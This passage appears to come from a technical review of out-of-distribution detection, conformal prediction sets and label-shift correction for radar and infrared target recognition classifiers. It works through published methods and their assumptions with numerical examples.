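Deep k-nearest neighbours normalised feature vectors to unit length from the start. Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds this step to the Mahalanobis distance, and Rainey and colleagues note that the change lets the distance work with a wider variety of networks. Normalisation helps because all classes share one covariance matrix. If some classes or images produce much longer vectors than others, the matrix includes that spread in length, and the fitted Gaussian becomes too wide for the remaining chips. An unfamiliar chip with a short vector can then lie within a normal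 distance of several class means. After normalisation, all vectors lie on a sphere and differ only in direction.

Normalising the feature vector discards its length, which is useful information. The last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, so halving the vector's length halves every logit (ignoring constant offsets). For example, logits of 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the energy rises from −6.0 to −3.2. Normalised distance doesn't change, which is a good reason to expect the two scores to miss different objects.

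### ViM and OpenMax

Two methods combine feature distance with the logits by adding an artificial "unknown" class to the softmax.

ViM (Virtual-logit Matching) first finds the principal components of the training features, the directions in which they vary most. It splits a new feature vector into a part that these directions explain and a remainder r. The length of the remainder, multiplied by a constant a, becomes the logit of the extra class:

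$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{e^{a\lVert r\rVert}}{e^{a\lVert r\rVert} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The engineer sets a so that, on the training chips, the extra logit is on average as large as the largest real one. If the extra logit is 3 for both chips from the start of this section, the chip with logits 6, 2 and 1 has a 5% probability of being unknown, and the chip with logits 2, −2 and −3 has a 73% probability. Ranking chips by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by a‖r‖ + E(x), so ViM is the energy score plus a penalty for features outside the usual directions. ViM is no better than the energy score at detecting unknowns whose features stay within those directions, and its results depend on how many directions the engineer keeps.

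OpenMax measures how far a chip lies from the centre of each high-scoring class. A Weibull distribution, fitted to the most distant correctly classified training chips of that class, converts the distance into a weight w between 0 and 1. OpenMax then moves a fraction w of the class's logit to the logit of the unknown class. If w is 0.5 for the top class of the first chip and 0 for the others, the known logits become 3, 2 and 1 and the unknown logit is 3. The top class and "unknown" then get 40% each. The Weibull fit is the weak point because it relies on the most distant chips of each class, and a small radar dataset has few of them.

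### Models of the image itself

A monitor can also compute a score without using the classifier, by modeling what familiar images look like. This requires a second network but no class labels. The simplest such network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Because the autoencoder learns only from familiar images, it should rebuild foreign ones badly. The method fails when a foreign image is so plain that almost any autoencoder can rebuild it.

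Likelihood models assign each image a probability density, and a low density should indicate a foreign image. A flow model, for example, uses an invertible function f to turn the image into a vector z = f(x) with a simple known distribution, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around the image.

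Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model's density can fail completely as an out-of-distribution score, although it sounds safer than a classifier's confidence. They trained a flow model on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then compared densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and SVHN house numbers 2.39. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total gap is about 3,300 bits, which means that on average the model gave a house number a density about 2^3,300 times higher than a new CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on clothing images likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way.

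Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which was indeed much higher for house numbers. But the problem persisted when they rebuilt the flow so that this term was the same for every image. They trace the effect to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. A one-dimensional Gaussian shows the core of it. If the model has variance σ² and the test data have the same mean but variance s², the average log density is

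$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The smaller s² is, the higher the result. Data that vary less than the training data lie near the peak of the density. Few or no training examples lie there, because in thousands of dimensions nearly all the probability is in a shell far from the peak. This also explains why the effect did not occur in reverse, when a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. A smooth, low-contrast radar chip could cause the same error, although this is inferred from results on photographs.

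One correction subtracts the log density under a second model trained on distorted images, which is meant to cancel whatever doesn't depend on content. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows that the results can depend heavily on brightness. With one kind of distortion, the AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 91% at normal brightness and 30% when the house numbers were dimmed to a fifth of their brightness. With another kind, it was above 99% on the darkest images and 31% on the brightest. This makes the correction a poor fit for infrared cameras, whose images change with temperature and time of day.

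### An autoencoder for radar clutter

Deciding whether a radar echo contains a target or only clutter, the unwanted return from sea or ground, is an older version of the same problem. Classical detectors assume a statistical model of the clutter and can no longer control their false-alarm rate when real sea clutter departs from that model. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns the clutter from data instead.

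One radar method uses a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score. The autoencoder is trained only on target-free profiles, which record the echo across 16 Doppler bins, or ranges of speed towards or away from the radar. It works on complex numbers, which keep the echo's phase as well as its strength, because phase reveals this motion. The threshold is set on separate clutter data so that 1% of clutter profiles raise an alarm. With 10,000 profiles, sampling error in that rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points, but a change in the sea could shift it much further.

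The clutter's strength and correlation also change with distance from the radar. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore estimate the clutter's covariance matrix from neighbouring range cells and multiply each echo by the inverse square root of that matrix. This step, called whitening, makes the clutter's components roughly uncorrelated and equal in power before the echo reaches the autoencoder. The researchers also combine the autoencoder with a classical detector. They convert each detector's score into a p-value, the share of clutter profiles that score at least as high, and sum the logarithms of the two p-values with adjustable weights. They use clutter data to set a new threshold for this sum.

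On real sea clutter recorded off South Africa, the autoencoder alone was worse than the best classical detector at zero Doppler, where the sea return is hardest to tell from a target. After whitening, the combination detected targets about 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the classical detector could in one recording, and 0.5 to 1 decibel weaker in the other. At most other speeds, the autoencoder alone generally outperformed the classical detector.

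In this work, "out of distribution" means anything that isn't clutter. The method would flag both a T72 and an unlisted bulldozer, so it could replace the prescreener in a target recognition system but can't check the label that the classifier assigns later.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images. Its noise estimate also approximates the gradient of the log density, the direction in which a noisy image would become more typical of the training set. Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a single diffusion model trained on photographs of faces. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unknown, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 9%, far below the 50% expected by chance.

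GEPC (Group-Equivariant Posterior Consistency) uses symmetry instead of likelihood. It adds noise to an image, computes the gradient s, repeats the computation on a flipped, rotated or slightly shifted copy, and undoes the change on the result. On familiar data the two gradients should nearly agree. For a transformation P_g and a noisy image x_t at noise level t, the mismatch is

$$R_t(x_t, g) = \left\lVert P_g^{-1}\, s(P_g x_t, t) - s(x_t, t) \right\rVert^2$$

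The score averages this over seven transformations and two noise levels. That takes 16 runs of the network, compared with 1,000 for the likelihood, and about 70 milliseconds per small image on a laptop graphics card. The average AUROC over nine pairs of datasets was 91%, slightly below the 93% of the best competing method. Every diffusion score in the comparison separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 poorly, with an AUROC of 48 to 62%. Those two datasets contain small photographs of different objects, so of the nine pairs, they are the most similar to listed and unlisted vehicles.

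The team also applied GEPC to SAR images of ships, using a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs. Patches of empty sea counted as familiar, and patches with a ship or wake counted as unknown. The AUROC was 85% when both came from the same dataset and 100% when the ships came from a different one. The perfect score may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than the ships. The reported FPR95 of zero for the same-dataset test must be an error, because a detector that accepts 95% of familiar patches and no unknown ones has an AUROC of at least 95%. GEPC assumes that familiar data still looks familiar after being flipped or rotated. That may suit open sea, but a vehicle's radar shadow always points away from the radar, so flipping or rotating the image can make the shadow point in an unfamiliar direction.

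### Training with outliers

All the methods so far leave the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure retrains it with a second set of images that belong to none of the classes. The loss adds a term for these outliers x′ to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j(x')\Big]$$

The second term is smallest when all K probabilities are equal, which is why *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as forcing a uniform softmax on outliers. With three classes, the term's minimum is log 3, or about 1.10. Outliers with logits of 6, 2 and 1 or 2, −2 and −3 both have a loss of 3.02, because the term still depends only on the gaps between logits. The weight λ sets the term's importance.

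Liu and colleagues train the energy instead. They add a penalty when a familiar image's energy lies above a margin m_in or an outlier's lies below a margin m_out:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

With a made-up m_out of −3, an outlier with the logits 2, −2 and −3 incurs no penalty because its energy, −2.0, is above m_out. Training can therefore leave its softmax confidence at 0.976, so a system trained this way has to use energy rather than softmax confidence to reject inputs.

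Both methods worked well on photographs. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, Liu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy training, compared with 33% for energy without retraining. But the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge, varied web collection, and the unknowns in the tests were also photographs. MSTAR and SAMPLE hold only a few thousand chips each, and outliers that don't resemble the unlisted vehicles may do little to help the network detect them.

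*An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses outliers to train a network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. Each logit z_c gives a concentration exp(z_c), and the sum of the concentrations is the precision, which measures how narrowly the distribution is concentrated around its mean. The precision equals the exponential of the negative energy, so it is about 414 for the first of the two chips and 7.6 for the second. Ordinary training can't control the precision separately because softmax divides by it. Gawlikowski and colleagues train the network to give outliers concentrations below 1, which requires every logit for an outlier to be negative.

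They state that the trained network can then handle any OOD data, even data unlike the outliers it was trained on. Their experiments can support this only for the shifts they tested. A claim about any OOD data needs a proof, and existing theorems limit what can be proved.

### What a guarantee has to assume

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether a method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as training data accumulate. They derive a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

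Overlap is the first obstacle. Suppose known and unknown vehicles sometimes produce the same chips. Let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No acceptance rule can accept known chips at a rate more than D above the rate for unknown chips, so

$$\text{FPR95} \ge 0.95 - D$$

If D is 0.6, any monitor that accepts 95% of known chips also accepts at least 35% of unknown ones, regardless of which score it uses or how much data its developers have. The limit is stricter for a monitor that uses features or logits, because the network may map different images to the same values.

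Even when known and unknown chips do not overlap, the training chips contain no information about where the unknowns lie. A useful monitor must accept chips slightly different from its training chips, so it also accepts chips in some region of feature space that no known vehicle occupies. If an unknown vehicle's chips all fall in that region, the monitor misses it every time. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption that restricts the unknowns, for instance that they always lie at least a minimum distance from the known chips in feature space. A nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold below that distance would then reject every unknown, and it would accept nearly all known chips once the training set covered every view closely enough.

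The number of chips this takes depends on the known data. A training set needs 459 chips to have a 99% chance of including at least one example of a view that makes up 1% of the data, and about 4,600 for a view that makes up 0.1%. Since views can be arbitrarily rare, no single number works for all cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, which requires one sample size that suffices for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the size depend on the distribution. The paper shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, and it provides algorithms for the learnable cases.

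Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. For target recognition, the most important assumption is that listed and unlisted vehicles are separated by a minimum distance. Nobody can verify this for a vehicle that has never been imaged, and two tanks of similar build are the most likely to violate it.

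## Conformal prediction sets and the exchangeability assumption

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a prediction set, a list of candidate classes, and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a rate the engineer chooses in advance, called coverage. It doesn't try to detect unlisted vehicles, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how far they lie from listed ones. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated network, but it assumes that the chips used to set the threshold are interchangeable with the chips in the field, which is often untrue in military use.

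### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a set of labelled calibration chips that played no part in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple form for classifiers:

1. Run the trained network on the n calibration chips. Give each chip the score s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of its true class. A high score means that the network did badly on that chip.
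2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores in ascending order. The threshold is the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration chips and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new chip, compute 1 − p for every class and list the classes that do not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.90. The set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10. A chip with probabilities of 0.87 for T72, 0.12 for BMP2 and 0.02 for truck gets the set {T72, BMP2}. The two chips with logits 6, 2, 1 and 2, −2, −3 both get a set with only the first class, because this score uses only softmax probabilities, which are the same for both chips.

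### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof depends only on the rank of one score among the others. Let s* be the score of the new chip's true class, which is unknown when the prediction is made.

1. The set contains the true class exactly when s* is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. If no scores are tied, this happens exactly when s* is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, counting s* itself.
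3. Exchangeability means that any ordering of the calibration chips and the new chip is equally likely. **This is the only step that uses it.** The score s* is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
4. The probability that s* has one of the k lowest ranks is

$$P(\text{true class in set}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the example this is exactly 90/100. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the proof that also allows ties, which can only raise the coverage.

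The coverage guarantee does not depend on the network's quality. An engineer can train on simulated SAMPLE chips, calibrate on measured ones, and still have the guarantee for further measured chips from the same source. If the simulation is poor, the prediction sets get larger, but coverage stays at 90%. This is useful in radar, where measured chips are scarce.

Conformal prediction can also produce empty sets. Suppose a network is right on 99.1% of chips, as Shaya's was on the standard MSTAR split. At 90% coverage, a tenth of the sets omit the true class. On at least 9% of chips, the network therefore ranks the true class first, but the threshold excludes it and every class below it, leaving the set empty. This happens because the 10% error rate set by the coverage level is much higher than the network's own, so an empty set is weak evidence that an object is unfamiliar. *Distribution-free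 uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) suggests always including the most likely class, which keeps the guarantee.

Chips split at random from one dataset are exchangeable by construction, so a test on such a split mostly confirms the theorem. If the calibration chips come from a depression angle of 17° and the aircraft looks down at 45°, the new scores will tend to rank near the top and step 3 fails. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that the method was designed for a setting where each true label becomes known before the next prediction. Operators of a targeting system may never learn the true labels, so they can't easily see that coverage has dropped.

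### What 90% coverage can hide

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. According to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), coverage with a particular small calibration set can miss the target noticeably. At a 10% error rate, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 chips and about 6 points for sets of 20.

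Coverage is also an average over inputs. If ten vehicle types are equally common, a system can cover nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth only 9% of the time, and still have 90% coverage overall. The same can happen with one viewing angle. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They recommend adaptive prediction sets, which add classes in order of probability until the running total reaches a threshold fitted on the calibration chips. These sets usually spread errors more evenly, but they don't guarantee coverage for each group. Tibshirani and colleagues consider it far too strong to require exact coverage at almost every individual input for every possible distribution.

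An operator who acts only when the set contains a single class can also face a higher error rate than the coverage suggests. Suppose half of all chips get a set containing every class, which always includes the true one, and the other half get a single class that is right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but 20% of the labels the operator acts on are wrong.

A prediction set can never cover a vehicle of an unlisted class, because the vehicle's true label is not among the candidates. If one object in five is unlisted and the system covers 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 72%. The method does not guarantee that the sets for unlisted vehicles will be large or empty. The chip with logits 2, −2 and −3 shows that such a set can contain a single class, predicted with high confidence.

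The ranking argument applies to an out-of-distribution score, but only for false alarms. If an engineer sets the monitor's threshold on 99 separate calibration chips in the same way, it will flag at most 10% of exchangeable familiar chips on average. Rainey and colleagues' monitors exceeded their intended false-alarm rate, probably because the team set the thresholds on training chips. Those chips were not exchangeable with new ones because the network had already been fitted to them. Using separate calibration chips would fix this.

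### Separate thresholds for each class

The simplest way to maintain coverage on a hard class is to give each class its own threshold, computed only from calibration chips of that class. The coverage guarantee then holds for each class separately, so prediction sets for T72s contain the correct label at the chosen rate even if other vehicles are easier to classify. The guarantee also holds under label shift, where class frequencies change but the distribution of images within each class does not.

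Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data. Each class needs enough chips for its sorted list to reach position k, which means at least 9 chips at a 10% error rate and 99 at a 1% error rate. With fewer chips, the prediction set must always include that class. Ten classes at a 1% error rate therefore need 990 calibration chips. Separate thresholds for three depression angles raise this to 2,970, more than twice the number of measured chips in the public part of SAMPLE. Separate thresholds for azimuth are harder still, because choosing the right one requires knowing which way an unidentified vehicle is facing.

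### Reweighting the calibration chips

Tibshirani and colleagues repair step 3 for covariate shift in a strict sense: the mix of images changes, but the probability of each class given the image does not. They weight each calibration chip by how much more common such an image is in the field:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the field}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

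Here x is the new chip. The threshold is now the lowest score at which the weights p_i of all calibration chips with scores up to that value add up to at least 1 − α. The new chip also has a weight, and its score is treated as infinite. If all the weights are equal, the threshold is again the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the new chip's weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the set must include every class.

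Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration chips come from 17° and 9 from 45°, while the field images are split evenly between the two angles. If nothing else has changed, the weights are 0.55 at 17° and 5.5 at 45°. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted chips this is worth:

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} \approx 33$$

The threshold is therefore about as variable as a threshold calibrated on 33 chips. If there are no calibration chips at 45°, the weight there would have to be infinite, so the method can't be used.

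Tibshirani and colleagues tested the repair on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They set a 90% target and averaged over 5,000 random splits:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled test inputs and used its odds as the density ratio. This worked well with five variables, but a radar chip has thousands of pixels, and they acknowledge that the ratio of two high-dimensional densities is difficult to estimate. They suggest using a simpler variable that drives the change instead. Depression angle could serve if the distribution of images at each angle stays the same.

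For label shift, the weight depends on the class instead of the image. If T72s make up one chip in ten in the calibration data and one in a thousand in the field, every T72 chip gets a weight of 0.01. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the guarantee holds if these ratios are known and the threshold is allowed to differ slightly between candidate classes. In a simulation, they raised the share of one class from 10% to 30% and cut another from 60% to 20%. Ordinary sets missed the target coverage, and reweighting restored it.

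The ratios usually have to be estimated from unlabelled field images, and the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples. In a test on wine-quality data, estimated ratios gave slightly worse coverage than true ones. The method also assumes that every class in the field is on the training list, so a single unlisted vehicle type violates this assumption.

### Bounding the loss when the shift is unknown

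*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber and colleagues, takes another approach. The engineer fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving older chips less weight, and accepts some loss of coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states their bound as

$$P(\text{true class in set}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

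Z is the sequence of calibration chips followed by the new chip, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with calibration chip i and the new chip swapped. If the swap doesn't change the sequence's distribution, the total variation distance d_TV between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ is 0, so there is no loss of coverage when the data are exchangeable.

If 49 old calibration chips have a distance of 0.6 and 50 recent ones have a distance of 0.05, equal weights reduce the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 58%. Giving the old chips a weight of 0.1 raises the guaranteed coverage to 80%, but the threshold then depends mostly on the 50 recent chips. Actual coverage may be much higher than the bound.

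This result doesn't require a density ratio or a particular kind of shift, so it applies more broadly than the other repairs. But calculating the distances requires knowing the field distribution. If all 99 distances are close to 1, the guaranteed coverage falls below zero, so the bound is useless.

### Why an opponent's equipment is the hard case

Both reweighting methods need a sample from the field. Before a conflict there may be few images of an opponent's vehicles as they will appear, with the camouflage, added armour and terrain their crews choose. Once such images are available, some may look like nothing in the calibration set, and no finite weight can correct for that.

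Weights also can't help when the relationship between images and classes changes. If an opponent puts out decoys that look like T-72s, images that would once have shown a tank now often show a decoy. This changes the probability of the class given the image, which Tibshirani and colleagues' method assumes stays the same.

An opponent may also react to the recogniser. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighting for covariate shift treats the test distribution as fixed and independent of the calibration data. Crews violate this assumption if they learn which vehicles or angles the system recognises well and then avoid them. The engineer would have to estimate new weights after each change, using images that the opponent helped to select.

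### Studies on radar and overhead images

Very little public work applies prediction sets to target recognition. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, calibrated the confidences of SAR classifiers and built prediction sets from them. They used transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on other data, and had only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. They tested on closed sets, where every target is on the classifier's list, and open sets, where some are not. Their abstract describes the prediction sets as statistically rigorous and says they include the true target at a user-defined error rate, but it gives no coverage rates, set sizes or chip counts. They gave a talk on the same subject in 2023, *Predicting calibrated confidence intervals for open set SAR target classification*.

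Their claim needs a qualification in the open-set case, since ordinary prediction sets can't cover an unlisted target. One could add "unknown" as a class, and the data in Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, would allow this. They train on ten target types plus three other vehicle types that share an "unknown" label, and keep further types for testing only. A set could then correctly contain "unknown", but the guarantee would require the unknown vehicles in the field to be exchangeable with those used for calibration. A vehicle type that nobody has imaged is unlikely to meet that condition.

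There seems to be no public study from 2025 or 2026 that applies conformal prediction to SAR or infrared target recognition. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes closest, but it uses aerial photographs.

Growing prediction sets could also serve as an alarm. Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, tested this by adding increasing noise to satellite photographs of ten kinds of land cover. They used adaptive prediction sets with a 5% error rate. The average set from a ResNet50 network grew from 1.2 classes to 7.7, but the average set from InceptionV3 stayed at about one class because the network remained confident on noisy images. The alarm therefore fails on overconfident networks, and Bhattacharjee and Jung recommend choosing a network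 that becomes uncertain under noise.

The work closest to military use, *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), comes from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and concerns detection instead of classification. It uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of an error measure other than coverage, in this case the share of real objects that the detector misses. The method lowers the detector's confidence threshold until the calibration images support the chosen limit.

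Copley and colleagues tested limits on missed objects of 10 to 30% for drone images of floating objects and 30 to 50% for satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 m. In both collections, the detector gave some real objects scores near zero, so a strict limit forces the threshold so low that many false detections pass. They warn that too many false detections frustrate the analyst. They were working towards operational deployment and planned to monitor satellite data for drift to know when to retrain.

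## When targets are rarer in the field than in training

Engineers often train a recogniser on roughly equal numbers of chips per class, but the classes are rarely balanced in practice. Suppose targets make up half of the training chips but only 2% of the objects in the field. A network that was perfectly calibrated in testing will then be far too confident when it reports a target. This change in class frequencies is called label shift. The class weights that correct conformal prediction sets for label shift can also correct the network's confidence.

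### Correcting the confidence with Bayes' rule

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives the correction by assuming that each class looks the same in the field as in training. Let p stand for probabilities in the training data, q for those in the field, x for a chip and y for a class.

1. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images within a class as p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) in training and q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y) in the field.
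2. If each class looks the same in both places, the two expressions are equal. Solving for q(y|x) gives p(y|x) times q(y)/p(y) times p(x)/q(x).
3. The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

$$q(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}\; p(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{q(y_j)}{p(y_j)}\; p(y_j \mid x)}$$

In other words, multiply each class probability by the class's field frequency divided by its training frequency, then renormalise.

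Suppose targets make up 50% of the training chips but only 2% of the chips in the field, and the network gives a chip a probability of 0.90 for "target" and 0.10 for "clutter". The correction multiplies each probability by that class's field frequency divided by its training frequency, which gives 0.90 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.036 for target and 0.10 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.196 for clutter. Dividing 0.036 by the sum of the two gives a corrected target probability of 0.155, so about 85% of such "target" labels are wrong. The network would have to report 0.98 for the corrected probability to reach 0.50.

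Temperature scaling can't make this correction. With two classes, it always leaves the chosen class at 50% or more, whatever the temperature.

OOD monitors may also miss this change, because each chip on its own still resembles the training data. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) applies Bayes' rule in the same way to radar detectors, where a detection is less likely to be a real target if targets are rare or the false-alarm rate is high.

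The system should decide whether to report a chip by weighing its corrected probability against how bad each kind of error is, not just by picking the more likely label. A system that calls everything clutter is right 98% of the time here but finds no targets. If missing a target is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should report every chip with a corrected probability above 1/21, or about 0.048, including the chip at 0.155. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) found that correcting the probabilities first also tended to improve several rules for deciding which images to reject.

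### Estimating how common targets are

The correction requires the field frequencies, but field images have no labels. One solution is to count the network's "target" calls and allow for its known error rates. Suppose tests on labelled chips show that the network calls 90% of targets and 10% of clutter "target". If targets make up a share q of field objects, the share r of "target" calls is

$$r = 0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{r - 0.1}{0.8}$$

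If the network calls 11.6% of field chips "target", then the share of targets is q = 0.016/0.8 = 2%, and the raw count overstates it almost sixfold.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They measure the network's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each label to each class, and solve the resulting system of linear equations. The network can be biased or badly calibrated, provided that three conditions hold:

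- Each class looks the same in the field as in the labelled data.
- Every class in the field also occurs in training.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which fails if the network can't tell two classes apart at all.

The estimate is poor when there are few field images. The table uses the example above, with a true target share of 2%, and assumes the 90% and 10% rates are known exactly. The last column shows what an original confidence of 0.90 becomes after correction, with negative estimates treated as zero.

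| Field chips | Standard error of estimated share | Range of 95% of estimates | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | −5.8% to 9.8% | 0 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | −0.5% to 4.5% | 0 to 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 1.2% to 2.8% | 0.10 to 0.20 |

With 100 chips, the estimate is negative about a quarter of the time. This happens when there are fewer than 10 "target" calls, which is less than clutter alone should produce. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero, which would make the system operate as if there were no targets.

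The error rates themselves also come from a limited number of labelled chips. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sources of error, for n labelled chips, m field chips and k classes:

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

Here w lists the true frequency ratios, ŵ lists the estimated ones, and C is a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how well the network separates the classes. It is 0.4 in the example, but would be 0.1 for a network with a 60% hit rate and a 40% false alarm rate, which would make the bound 16 times larger. Collecting images for longer increases m, but Lipton and colleagues point out that it also makes the estimate less current if the frequencies are changing.

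An engineer can also avoid estimating how common each class is in the field. Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which uses the decision rule for the least favourable class frequencies. With two classes and equal costs, this usually means giving both classes the same error rate. The example network already has equal error rates, so it is wrong on 10% of objects however rare targets are, but when 2% of objects are targets, most of its "target" labels are false.

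### Estimating frequencies from the probabilities

Counting labels treats a "target" call at 51% confidence like one at 99%. Saerens and colleagues use the probabilities instead, with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the training frequencies as the estimate.
2. Correct every field chip's probabilities with the formula above, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all field chips. The averages are the new estimate.
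4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the example network gives every chip a target probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. EM's estimate of the share of targets then falls from 50% to 19%, 10%, 7% and 5% in the first four rounds and eventually settles at 2%. Matrix inversion gives the same estimate in this case because the network has only two possible outputs.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on two artificial classes, training small networks on equal numbers of each. When one class made up 10% of 1,000 test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average and matrix inversion at 18.1%. Matrix inversion's larger bias may be partly because the team measured the confusion matrix on the training data, where networks usually make fewer errors. Correcting the outputs with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true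 frequencies. But EM's overestimate still left confidence in the rare class too high. At an estimated share of 14.7%, an original confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.61, when it should be 0.50. The team did not test shares below 10%.

In a second experiment, cutting the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 hardly changed the estimates. However, these estimates were averages over ten runs, which can stay stable even when single estimates vary widely, and an operator has only one estimate.

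The correction slightly reduced accuracy, from 87.0% to 86.9%, when frequencies had not changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the new frequencies fit the field data significantly better than the old ones. In their experiment, the test detected the change in every shifted test set and raised no false alarms in ten unshifted ones.

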